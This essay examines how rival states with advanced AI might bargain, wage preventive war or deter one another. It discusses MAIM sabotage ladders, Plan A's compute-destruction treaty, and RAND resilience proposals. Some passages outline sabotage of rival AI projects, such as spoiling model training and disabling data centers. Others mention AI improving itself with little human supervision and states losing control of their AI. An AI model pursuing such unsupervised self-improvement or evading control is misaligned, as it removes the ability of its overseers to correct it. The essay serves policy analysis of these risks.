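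Both problems show up in a simple example. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 a year for the next ten years, or 1,000 in total. The winner of a war now would get all of it. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and would lose 50 in the fighting whether or not it won. Fighting is therefore worth 500 − 50 = 450 to each, and both would prefer any division that gave each more than 450, such as an equal split of 500 each.

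Suppose A's superintelligence secretly finds a flaw in B's defenses that raises A's chance of winning to 80 percent. War is now worth 750 to A. But B still thinks the odds are even, so it won't concede more than 550, and A attacks. If B had known about the flaw, it would have valued war at only 150 and would have conceded 800. B would have reason to doubt A if A announced the flaw, because A could gain from claiming to have found one even if it hadn't. If A proved it by showing B the flaw, B could repair it.

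A commitment problem can cause war even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose states A and B would have even odds in a war today, but both know that from next year A will be able to take everything with almost no losses. Both would prefer an equal split for ten years to a war now. A can promise that split, but next year it will gain by breaking the promise, and B will be unable to stop it. The most that A can reliably give B is all of this year's 100. Fighting now is worth 450 to B, so B attacks. This is a preventive attack, one meant to stop a future shift in power. B may attack even if it doesn't think A is planning to, and even if A sincerely intends to keep its word.

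A fast shift in power can cause a war that a slower shift of the same size would not. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise next year from 50 to 60 percent and then stay there. With nine years left, war next year would be worth 40 percent of 900, minus 50, or 310 to B, and A would have no reason to offer B more than that. Even if A gave B all of this year's 100, B would end up with 410, which is less than the 450 it expects from fighting now. But if A's chance rises only to 55 percent next year, B can expect 355 from then on and up to 100 this year, for a total of 455, which is just enough to keep the peace. A could then gain another five points in the following year, and B would still have no reason to fight.

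First-strike advantages also create a commitment problem. If the side that attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning, striking first is worth 650 to either A or B. No division of 1,000 can give both of them that much. Even if they agreed on a division, each would be tempted to attack before the other did. Secure retaliatory forces help by making war more destructive. If the damage to each side were 300 instead of 50, striking first would be worth only 400, and an equal split would again be better for both.

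*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, gives the cost of peace as another reason to fight. If A and B each had to spend 10 a year on arms to deter the other, an equal split would be worth only 400 to each after ten years. A war worth 450 would look better if the winner could then stop spending. Two superintelligent states might have to spend enormous sums to stay level with each other, so the cost of peace could become a serious problem even if neither expected to be attacked.

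### How advanced AI makes bargaining harder

AI easily creates private information. A government can use satellites to count a rival's tanks and estimate the size of its data centers, but not to learn which algorithms are running inside. Outsiders know even less when developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies in a rival's leading project would help, although their reports might also alarm the government that sent them. More transparency probably makes a bargain easier to find, but it could also reveal that the rival is much further ahead than expected.

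The commitment problem looks worse. If the first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals have to consider whether it would keep its treaties afterward. Today a country that breaks a treaty may lose trade and allies, but those penalties would mean little to a state that could dominate all the others. Its rivals might let it build superintelligence if it could guarantee to leave them alone and share the wealth. Without such a guarantee, they may have a self-interested reason to attack before it succeeds.

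A country leading in AI could reassure a weaker rival by giving it something now, but advanced chips or access to a powerful model would also change who will be stronger next year. States have faced the same difficulty when bargaining over territory of military value, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. The leader could instead offer money or territory without military value, though the rival might decide that neither was worth much if it could not defend them.

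Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when these pressures would lead to war. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This seems plausible, because a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to start a war over a technology that might never work, while a state that already had AGI would know its value and could use it in the attack.

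Their framework has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a revised version published by RAND:

- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including conflict in the form of extreme demands from a stronger rival

States are most likely to attack if their leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, other states have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

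Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that policymakers need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but those who come to believe in its power are also more likely to consider attacking a rival's project. He doesn't think this is a decisive reason to keep policymakers uninformed.

Some of this planning has already entered public debate. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the United States conduct an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, described the report as suggesting military strikes, although the recommendation was for an exercise. A Chinese official who saw only the headline would have some reason to think an attack more likely, which would raise *q*.

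Burdette and Demelash write about the race to AGI, and their conclusion makes it harder to see how a balance would form, since the first state to build AGI may attack to keep its monopoly. Once two states both had superintelligence, the four variables would favor different choices. A preventive attack would probably be less effective against a rival whose own superintelligence was defending it, and more costly if that rival could still retaliate. But shifts in power could be faster than any in the past, and they could keep coming, so a bargain that A and B reach this year might have to survive a new generation of AI next year and another after that.

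### What the game-theoretic models find

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, first models the race between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, is therefore mutual sabotage.

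Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might bring, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each intensifies competition and makes the situation less stable. The outlook improves only when he includes the accumulating dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. These risks threaten both countries and could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

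Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a choice between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, representing risks such as loss of control or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

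(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20 percent. The gain is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the outcome depends on the shared cost. Each cell in this table gives one country's expected payoff.

| This country's choice | Rival's choice | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
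| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 74 | 44 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. When *c* is 40, a country does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful too. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 20 by accelerating and −4 by being careful. Like the hunters waiting for the stag, the countries could then cooperate, but each needs some way to check that the other is doing so.

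Repetition can make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats now may suffer for it later, but it helps less the sooner AGI seems likely to arrive and end the game. In one version of the model, the countries choose a strategy and keep it until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from AI along the way. If *c* is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is an equilibrium as long as it earns a country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be 14.

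Repetition can support cooperation in this model and worsen competition in Root's because the two models describe different choices. Repetition helps only if the victim of cheating can punish the cheater in a later round. A successful disarming strike ends the game, as AGI does in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Rival superintelligent states might cooperate for decades on trade and safety, each punishing the other's small violations, and still have no way to punish the most serious violation, a successful disarming strike.

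Neither model shows which game the United States and China are playing, because that depends on payoffs nobody has measured. Both also treat a country as one player with settled preferences, although a president, a general and the head of an AI company might disagree about how bad a loss of control would be. The models do show that a modest change in how leaders judge the risks could turn a situation where promises are worthless into one where promises work as long as each side can check that the other is keeping them.

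### Hiding, building and attacking

Some AI safety researchers have argued, more bleakly, that even states whose AIs obey them perfectly would face a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. The first AIs capable of recursive self-improvement (doing the research that makes the next AI more capable) would probably follow their holders' orders, but they might not be strong enough to stop everyone else from building similar systems without a great deal of violence. Their holders might also be unwilling to try, since sabotaging a nuclear power's project could lead to nuclear war. The technology would therefore spread.

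Sooner or later, one nation could order its AI to hide, build automated factories and improve itself until it found a way to win. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. The attack might involve drones aimed at rival leaders and data centers, faked messages that set off a nuclear exchange, or asteroids diverted toward enemy territory. Causing one explosion by surprise is easier than preventing every possible explosion, so the first nation to attack would probably win. Each nation would know that the others could be preparing in secret, and that waiting would only give them more time.

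In the first-strike condition, secrecy raises *d*, because the rival has no chance to prepare, and raises *q*, because no state can rule out an attack by another. A large enough prize could make striking better than waiting even for a state that felt safe. The winner might also leave no rival able to punish it, which would remove the usual benefits of repeated play.

One objection is that the argument requires attack to be both hard and easy. If striking first can win, the first state with a superintelligence should have been able to stop all its rivals, and if it could not, a later attacker should not be able to defeat them either. The best reply is that the difficulty changes with time. The first AI might be too weak, while its successor ten years later might be strong enough. A government might also put off a dangerous operation and then attempt a bloodier one when it felt cornered.

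This reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the attacker would win. After ten years the rivals would have stronger AIs too, and they would have spent part of that time looking for hidden factories and improving their defenses. To win, the attacker would have to make more progress in secret than its rivals made in the open with most of the world's computing power. That could happen if a single discovery were decisive, but it is much less likely if weapons depend on large industries, which use energy and materials that a rival could notice.

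It is also doubtful that the world favors attack so strongly. Biotechnology is probably the clearest case where it does, because a pathogen can spread by itself while a defense has to reach billions of people. Other kinds of conflict look less one-sided, and Weisiger's evidence that competent enemies adapt to new weapons counts against the idea that whoever moves first generally wins. But one kind of attack might be enough. If a nation could kill a rival's population with engineered pathogens and protect its own, it would matter little that tanks and missiles still favored the defender. The attacker would still have to worry about weapons set to retaliate without human orders, because a pathogen would not disable them.

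A more hopeful objection is that every leader would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a fight to the finish would end in disaster, and cooperation were possible, the superintelligences should be able to recognize this and tell their governments. Such advice would help a great deal in a stag hunt, where the main danger is that two sides who both want peace fail to trust each other. The AIs might find a way for each side to verify that the other is holding back, or notice that a supposed threat was harmless.

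Good advice would not get nations out of a true prisoner's dilemma, because striking would be better whatever the rival did, and an honest adviser would have to say so. Nor would it solve a commitment problem. In the earlier example, B attacks because it correctly predicts what A will do once A is stronger. Superhuman advisers could help only by changing the situation, for example by designing a promise that A could not break.

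The bleak argument leads to a milder conclusion than its premises suggest. A handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for some time, as nine nuclear states do now, but not indefinitely unless the AIs devised methods of coordination that nobody has yet thought of. This seems about right, because a few governments can watch one another closely and deter attacks on a typical day, but neither ability guarantees that *d* and *q* will stay low through every new discovery. The argument's proponents hope leaders will grasp the danger early enough to agree on a moratorium, stop the technology from spreading and share its benefits.

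### Whether the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous

Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in Perry World House's collection. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. When a state can't distinguish a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones, it assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, which alarms the rival. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when this kind of uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles because much of it consists of code and data inside private companies.

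She therefore argues that developing AGI quickly could be safer than developing it slowly, as long as the major powers can see roughly what the others are doing. Sharing test results and estimates of computing power might be enough, without publishing the models themselves. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting and learn how a blockade or new sanctions would look to the other side. If rival governments ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other.

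Kreps is most convincing about private information. In the first-strike condition, simulations and better monitoring could lower an exaggerated estimate of *q*, and the table of nervous governments shows how much that could matter. She also recognizes that openness is hard to achieve. A state that revealed its progress while its rival hid its own might put itself at a disadvantage, and code is easier to hide than a missile.

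Her argument does much less to solve the commitment problem. In the bargaining example, B attacks because it knows that A is about to become much stronger. If B could see A's progress clearly, it would be more certain of this, and faster progress would leave A less time to prevent an attack by making concessions. Uncertainty might keep the peace for a while, since B could hope that A's project would fail. Speed and transparency could therefore reduce the danger of a war by mistake while increasing the danger of a preventive war that both sides fully understood.

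The length of the uncertain period is also in dispute. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the period that worries Kreps will be short even without deliberate acceleration, leaving little time to build the monitoring her proposal depends on.

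The uncertainty would continue even after both sides had superintelligence. Each would know that its rival's system was extremely capable, but not what that system had recently discovered or what its successor could do. Shared simulations would be of limited help if each government suspected that the other had left its best weapon out of the model.

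## Deterrence by sabotage, and resilience as the alternative

A state that fears a rival's AI project can try to cripple it without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent, a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Several analysts at RAND would instead make each country's AI so hard to destroy that nobody has much reason to try. A government can't fully adopt both approaches, because MAIM would leave exposed the same data centers that the RAND analysts would protect.

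### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the fear that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or would endanger everyone by losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to interfere with threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, and they want to make that interference more predictable.

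States would watch one another's chips, computing power and data centers, and track what leading AI scientists were working on. The clearest trigger for action would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one while humans were supervising very little.

A state that saw a rival heading that way would respond in steps:

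1. Its spies learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of a model, so that it turns out weaker than its developers expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centers.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because a rival that expects to lose its project as soon as it tries to break away has less reason to try. MAIM differs from Root's model, where the two countries sabotage each other in equilibrium, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make most of it unnecessary.

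Several measures would keep the arrangement stable. Governments would discuss which activities they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would prepare cyberattacks that could disable a project without bombs, and put data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill few civilians. They would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, to avoid attacking a data center that was only running a chatbot. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance. Later, they could add AI-assisted inspections and devices that verify the location of chips.

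*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states can already sabotage leading AI projects. They use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather spend on the AI race.

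### Whether anyone would see the danger in time

The arrangement depends on each state knowing roughly how close its rivals are to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often won't know. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress can also come in sudden bursts, and it may be spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models.

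Spying might not solve the problem, and it could make the race worse. An agent who can report on a rival's progress can probably steal the rival's methods too. A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to pretend to be behind.

Governments had much clearer evidence in the nuclear age. According to Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive material after the first Soviet atomic test. The first superintelligence would probably leave no such traces in the air. Even with the radioactive samples, some senior American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over, and others had to bring them more evidence.

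Even a careful government might often be mistaken, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is about to break away. The government's intelligence agencies would notice 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when nothing was happening. The chance of a correct alarm is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false.

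The agencies could demand stronger evidence. If this cut false alarms to 1 percent but meant detecting only 60 percent of real attempts, about three alarms in four would be correct. But the government would miss the other 40 percent of attempts, and missing one might be fatal. Arnold fears that this dilemma would set off a spiral of mutual fear, with each side tempted to attack first over a breakthrough that might not exist.

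Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. A government that had never heard of MAIM would still misread its rival and might still attack. They think MAIM would help by giving governments a reason to accept inspections and respond in stages. They also point out that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

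They are right about the general danger, and the stages do help with false alarms. A government could respond to a doubtful alarm with more spying or a small act of sabotage, and keep missile strikes for cases with much stronger evidence. But this works only if there is time to go through the stages. If a recursion took two weeks, a government that waited for better evidence might run out of time to act on it. MAIM would also add to the risk by committing governments to act on signs they might otherwise have decided to live with.

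### Where to draw the line, and what to hit

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early RAND critique of MAIM. Michael Mazarr has since restated its main points and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

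Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursion is a usable threshold, and that deterrence doesn't need precise ones. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also influence behavior without defining the word exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to work. In their scenario, governments would keep talking, and one could use an early act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

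The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. Everyone can tell when a power grid has gone down, and a state that wants to avoid retaliation can leave the grid alone. AI research, however, moves a little closer to the forbidden activity every month for ordinary commercial reasons. If AIs did 80 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 90 percent the next and 97 percent the year after, it would be hard to say when it had crossed the line. A rival could also make each step too small to justify a serious response.

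The RAND analysts' other objection, as Mazarr writes, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is true, few leaders would believe the most powerful threat in MAIM.

But sabotage can succeed with far less complete destruction than a disarming nuclear strike requires. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles and 300 important data centers, and an attack disables 90 percent of either. Thirty surviving missiles could still devastate the attacker, but thirty surviving data centers would leave the country with about a tenth of its computing power, which would slow its research severely. The attacker might only need to disable the few sites large enough to train the best models, or interrupt the supply of replacement chips.

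The damage might not last, though. A country can keep copies of its algorithms and of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and resume work on its remaining hardware or buy more. This makes it hard to find a threat for MAIM that is both credible and effective. Governments would readily believe a threat of covert cyberattack, but such an attack might delay a project by only weeks. Bombing every large data center would delay it much longer, but few governments would start a war with a nuclear power over an ambiguous warning.

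Even a believable threat might fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that stops its program in response to a threat loses about as much as it would if its rival sabotaged the program. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a country and having no program is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and the country loses only its program, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*). That is never less than the 0 from stopping, so the threat gives it no reason to stop.

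Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the country has more than two choices. Under MAIM, countries would reserve the most severe threats for especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, and leave slower development alone. If slower development in the open is worth 40, the country should race only if 100(1 − *s*) is more than 40, so a 60 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. This defends the idea that sabotage could change how a country develops AI, but it gives much less reason to think that sabotage could persuade a country to give up superintelligence altogether. Slower development would also lose most of its value if the country believed that its rival was secretly racing.

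### The reversal of nuclear deterrence

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. Under MAIM, each side can strike first at the other's AI and regularly reminds the other that it might.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence but think critics make too much of the difference. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while MAIM stops a project before it becomes dangerous, so MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also set a lower standard for success, since MAIM has to hold only for "some years", until states can move to something they can verify better.

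The comparison with Iran shows why MAIM would be difficult. The United States could attack Iranian facilities without facing a nuclear response or a similar attack on its own facilities. MAIM is supposed to operate between nuclear powers that can each sabotage the other, so a government that disabled a Chinese or American project would have to expect an attack on its own project, and perhaps something worse.

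The analogy with nuclear deterrence also leaves open what a data center corresponds to. In the Cold War, stability depended on cities being vulnerable and retaliatory weapons being safe. A data center that runs hospitals, banks and factories is somewhat like a city, because its owner would lose a great deal if a rival destroyed it. A data center that designs weapons and directs defenses is more like a missile silo, and leaving it exposed invites a first strike. Before anyone has superintelligence, a data center training a new model is perhaps closest to a weapons factory that has not yet produced anything. MAIM is most plausible in that period, when a state can still attack before its rival has the weapon.

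### What would be left of MAIM in a balance of power

MAIM was originally meant to stop one state from reaching superintelligence alone, and that purpose is mostly gone once several states have it. Each state would have copies of its superintelligence in many places, and the system could help defend its own data centers. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, giving it in effect a veto over its rival's threats. If both countries had superintelligence, each might have that veto.

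Sabotage could still be useful against the next generation of AI. If two states had roughly equal superintelligences and one started a huge project to improve its own, the other would have much the same reason to interfere as before. It might notice the project because of the large amounts of energy and hardware required, and could perhaps corrupt the new system's training data or stop shipments of the chips it needed. But the target would already have a superintelligence to trace the sabotage and plan a response.

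The difference between stopping a project and disarming a state would also become harder to see. Suppose A's superintelligence manages its missile defenses and finds flaws in its computer networks. B might disable the data centers where it runs only to prevent a dangerous upgrade, but A would see its defenses fail and could reasonably conclude that an invasion or a nuclear strike was next. Governments could reduce this danger by running their military systems on separate hardware and telling rivals which sites did what, although rivals might not believe them.

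Sabotage could still be useful if a state lost control of its superintelligence. Other states might be able to disable it from outside, using the same tools that threaten a controlled superintelligence, and both sides might welcome this. That is a reason to keep some ability to sabotage, but it doesn't require anyone to threaten every ambitious project.

### Keeping the data centers within a rival's reach

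*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would make vulnerability part of a treaty. In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2030 to prevent an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of recursive self-improvement), and they reach superintelligence only around 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, the deal would also require the largest training centers to publish their research and would spread AI among many companies and countries. If the deal broke down, the new computing power built under it would be destroyed.

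This last provision is called mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a version of MAIM. Unlike the original, it has a treaty that defines violations, and both parties make the sabotage easy in advance. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the rival regularly sent them encrypted messages. If China detected American cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centers, and the United States could do the same to China.

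Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first have to find the existing chips. They would also jointly control the supply of new ones and put all chips in data centers that both sides could audit. Controlling new chips should be fairly easy because so few companies can design them. An estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips can be found. The missing 1.5 percent would matter less as legitimate data centers grew, but they would matter again if the deal failed and the rest were destroyed.

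Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the most detailed criticism. The plan would hold back software while allowing hardware to grow, so the world would accumulate enough computing power for a much faster intelligence explosion. Computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

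These figures leave very little time to enforce the treaty. Suppose it takes a week to detect cheating and destroy the cheater's data centers. In 2030 the cheater would be 2 percent of the way through a year-long explosion when the missiles arrived. In 2033 it would be about halfway through, and could already have copied its best models to a hidden site. In 2040 it would have finished six days before the strike. The estimate behind these numbers is very uncertain, and a shortage of some other resource could slow the explosion. But the enforcers would have to get faster every year to keep the same margin of safety.

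The victim of cheating might also decide not to retaliate. The same fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would discourage the side that is supposed to enforce the deal. If China destroyed American data centers, the United States would destroy Chinese ones. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A president would have to accept that loss based on an inspectors' report that might be wrong.

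China would have a further reason to hesitate before enforcing the treaty. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Both also keep some older chips in storage, outside the treaty. The United States holds 80 percent of these and China 8 percent, roughly the proportions of today's stocks. Enforcement would leave only the stored chips, raising the American advantage over China to ten to one, from less than two to one. China would enforce the treaty only if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than it feared American dominance.

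Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers automatically when they detected a violation. This would keep governments from hesitating, but every false alarm would cause enormous economic damage. If the monitoring system had a 1 percent chance each year of raising a false alarm, the chance of accidentally wrecking much of the world economy within a decade would be almost 10 percent.

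Governments with exposed data centers would also be under pressure to use them before losing them. Imagine the deal is close to collapse in 2038, and the United States knows that China could shut down American data centers within hours. If the United States waits, it may lose them without having gained anything. If it immediately starts an intelligence explosion, it might finish before China reacts, or at least have better algorithms to save. China knows this and has the same temptation. The vulnerable bombers of the 1950s created similar pressure to launch early.

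The pressure would be weaker if monitoring were fast enough that a cheater always lost its data centers before achieving anything useful. Mutually assured compute destruction therefore depends heavily on speed and becomes less stable with each year of hardware growth. A third power makes the arrangement even harder to maintain. If European data centers were divided between sites near the United States and sites near China, Washington would have to rely on Beijing to destroy half of them, and Europe and China could cheat together.

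Forethought leans toward a different deal, which would avoid some of these problems. It would ban new computing hardware at first and let software improve slowly. There would be less hardware to destroy and less to fight over, and governments could build more later, whereas they would be very reluctant to dismantle what they had. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AIs whose abilities come from clever software may be harder to understand than large models that reason in plain language.

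If states still used mutually assured compute destruction after 2040, the data centers within a rival's reach would contain the superintelligences themselves. Each government could switch off the system its rival relied on most for advice and defense. This would give both sides great power to enforce a treaty, but also a weapon that worked best when used first. The arrangement could be stable only if each state could retaliate without those data centers, for example with submarines whose crews could act alone.

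### Making AI hard to destroy

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- They would learn as much as possible about AI programs abroad, and build systems for detecting misuse and loss of control.
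- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make its AI systems, and society in general, much harder to disable.

Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's proposal. He would hide and disperse AI infrastructure, fortify it, defend it against physical and digital attacks, and build spare capacity. He would also protect power and water systems, improve cybersecurity, train the population, and prepare to run reduced services after an attack. A country protected this way could still retaliate by several means, so no rival could expect a surprise attack to go unpunished. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

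The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. Mazarr expects many small steps rather than a single leap, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. Biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions involve so many interacting causes and so much chance that greater intelligence won't bring proportionate results. Even a brilliant discovery takes years to test and manufacture. He also expects developers to need new kinds of models and more complicated hardware networks, which would make progress more uneven still. On this view, no country would suddenly become unbeatable.

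He has some historical support. Modern War Institute cites Jeffrey Ding's research on technologies such as electricity. These took decades to spread through economies, and a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than who invented them. Mazarr adds that neither government currently acts as if a decisive moment were close. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest Chinese experts see a longer contest over how widely countries use AI.

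Gradual progress would make resilience much easier. Suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival and the military value of AI doubles every three years. The leader's AI is then about 12 percent more valuable than the rival's. If the value doubles every two months, the leader's AI is eight times as valuable, and the rival's fortified data centers may be obsolete before they are finished. The slow spread of electricity is weak evidence that AI will spread slowly, because AI can do much of the work of adoption itself, such as designing power stations.

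Uneven progress in AI may also be less comforting than Mazarr suggests, because a state doesn't need to be superhuman at everything to disarm a rival. If its AI were mediocre at biology and economics but extraordinarily good at breaking into computers, the rival's lead in other fields might be of little use during an attack that took only a few hours. Uneven progress does make a complete monopoly less likely, but it might produce more sudden advantages in particular kinds of weapons. Protecting a country by several means is a sensible response to this risk, which may be the best argument for Mazarr's approach even if he is wrong about the speed of progress.

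*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related proposal for the years before and during the arrival of AGI. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared.

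*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous assessment of the strategy, details how the United States would fortify, duplicate and disperse AI infrastructure and protect important personnel. A new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI would help it notice dangerous military applications and respond quickly. The strategy includes nothing comparable to Mazarr's commitment not to attack a rival's AI.

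Frelinger and Mueller think racing to AGI requires too many favorable assumptions. The United States would have to reach AGI first, gain a large advantage quickly, keep it for a long time, manage the disruption at home, and avoid a preventive attack by a rival. If each of these had an 80 percent chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. Some of them probably go together, which would raise the figure, but these are still a lot of assumptions to stake a country's security on.

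Their own strategy also relies on hopeful assumptions. If benefits spread slowly and fast followers catch up, a resilient country that came second would suffer only a temporary disadvantage. The anonymous assessment objects that an AI able to improve itself could widen the gap faster than anyone could adapt. A resilient country would then survive the first few months only to become irrelevant. Goldstein and Salib argue that a nuclear state could lose the race and still defend its territory, which partly answers this objection, but only if its nuclear weapons remain effective.

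The assessment also finds a contradiction in how Rideout would use intelligence. MAIM's critics say that nobody can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet Rideout needs an agency that can spot dangerous applications early. This criticism seems too harsh. A new fleet of drones or satellites is usually easier to notice than a better algorithm. A mistake would also do much less harm, because a government that misread the evidence might waste money on the wrong defense under Rideout, whereas under MAIM it might bomb a data center.

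### How protection could alarm a rival

Beijing might see American bunkers and dispersed data centers as preparation for an attack, even if Washington considers them peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily fortified race would cause panic. A state that expected to lose its ability to disrupt a rival's project might attack while it still could. This danger could be greatest during the years it takes to build the fortifications.

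Protecting the means of retaliation seems safer than shielding the population, judging by the Cold War case for secure missiles and against missile defenses. In the earlier first-strike example, a state that felt safe had to be about 91 percent sure of disarming its rival before striking first. If better defenses halved its loss from retaliation, it would have to be only about 83 percent sure.

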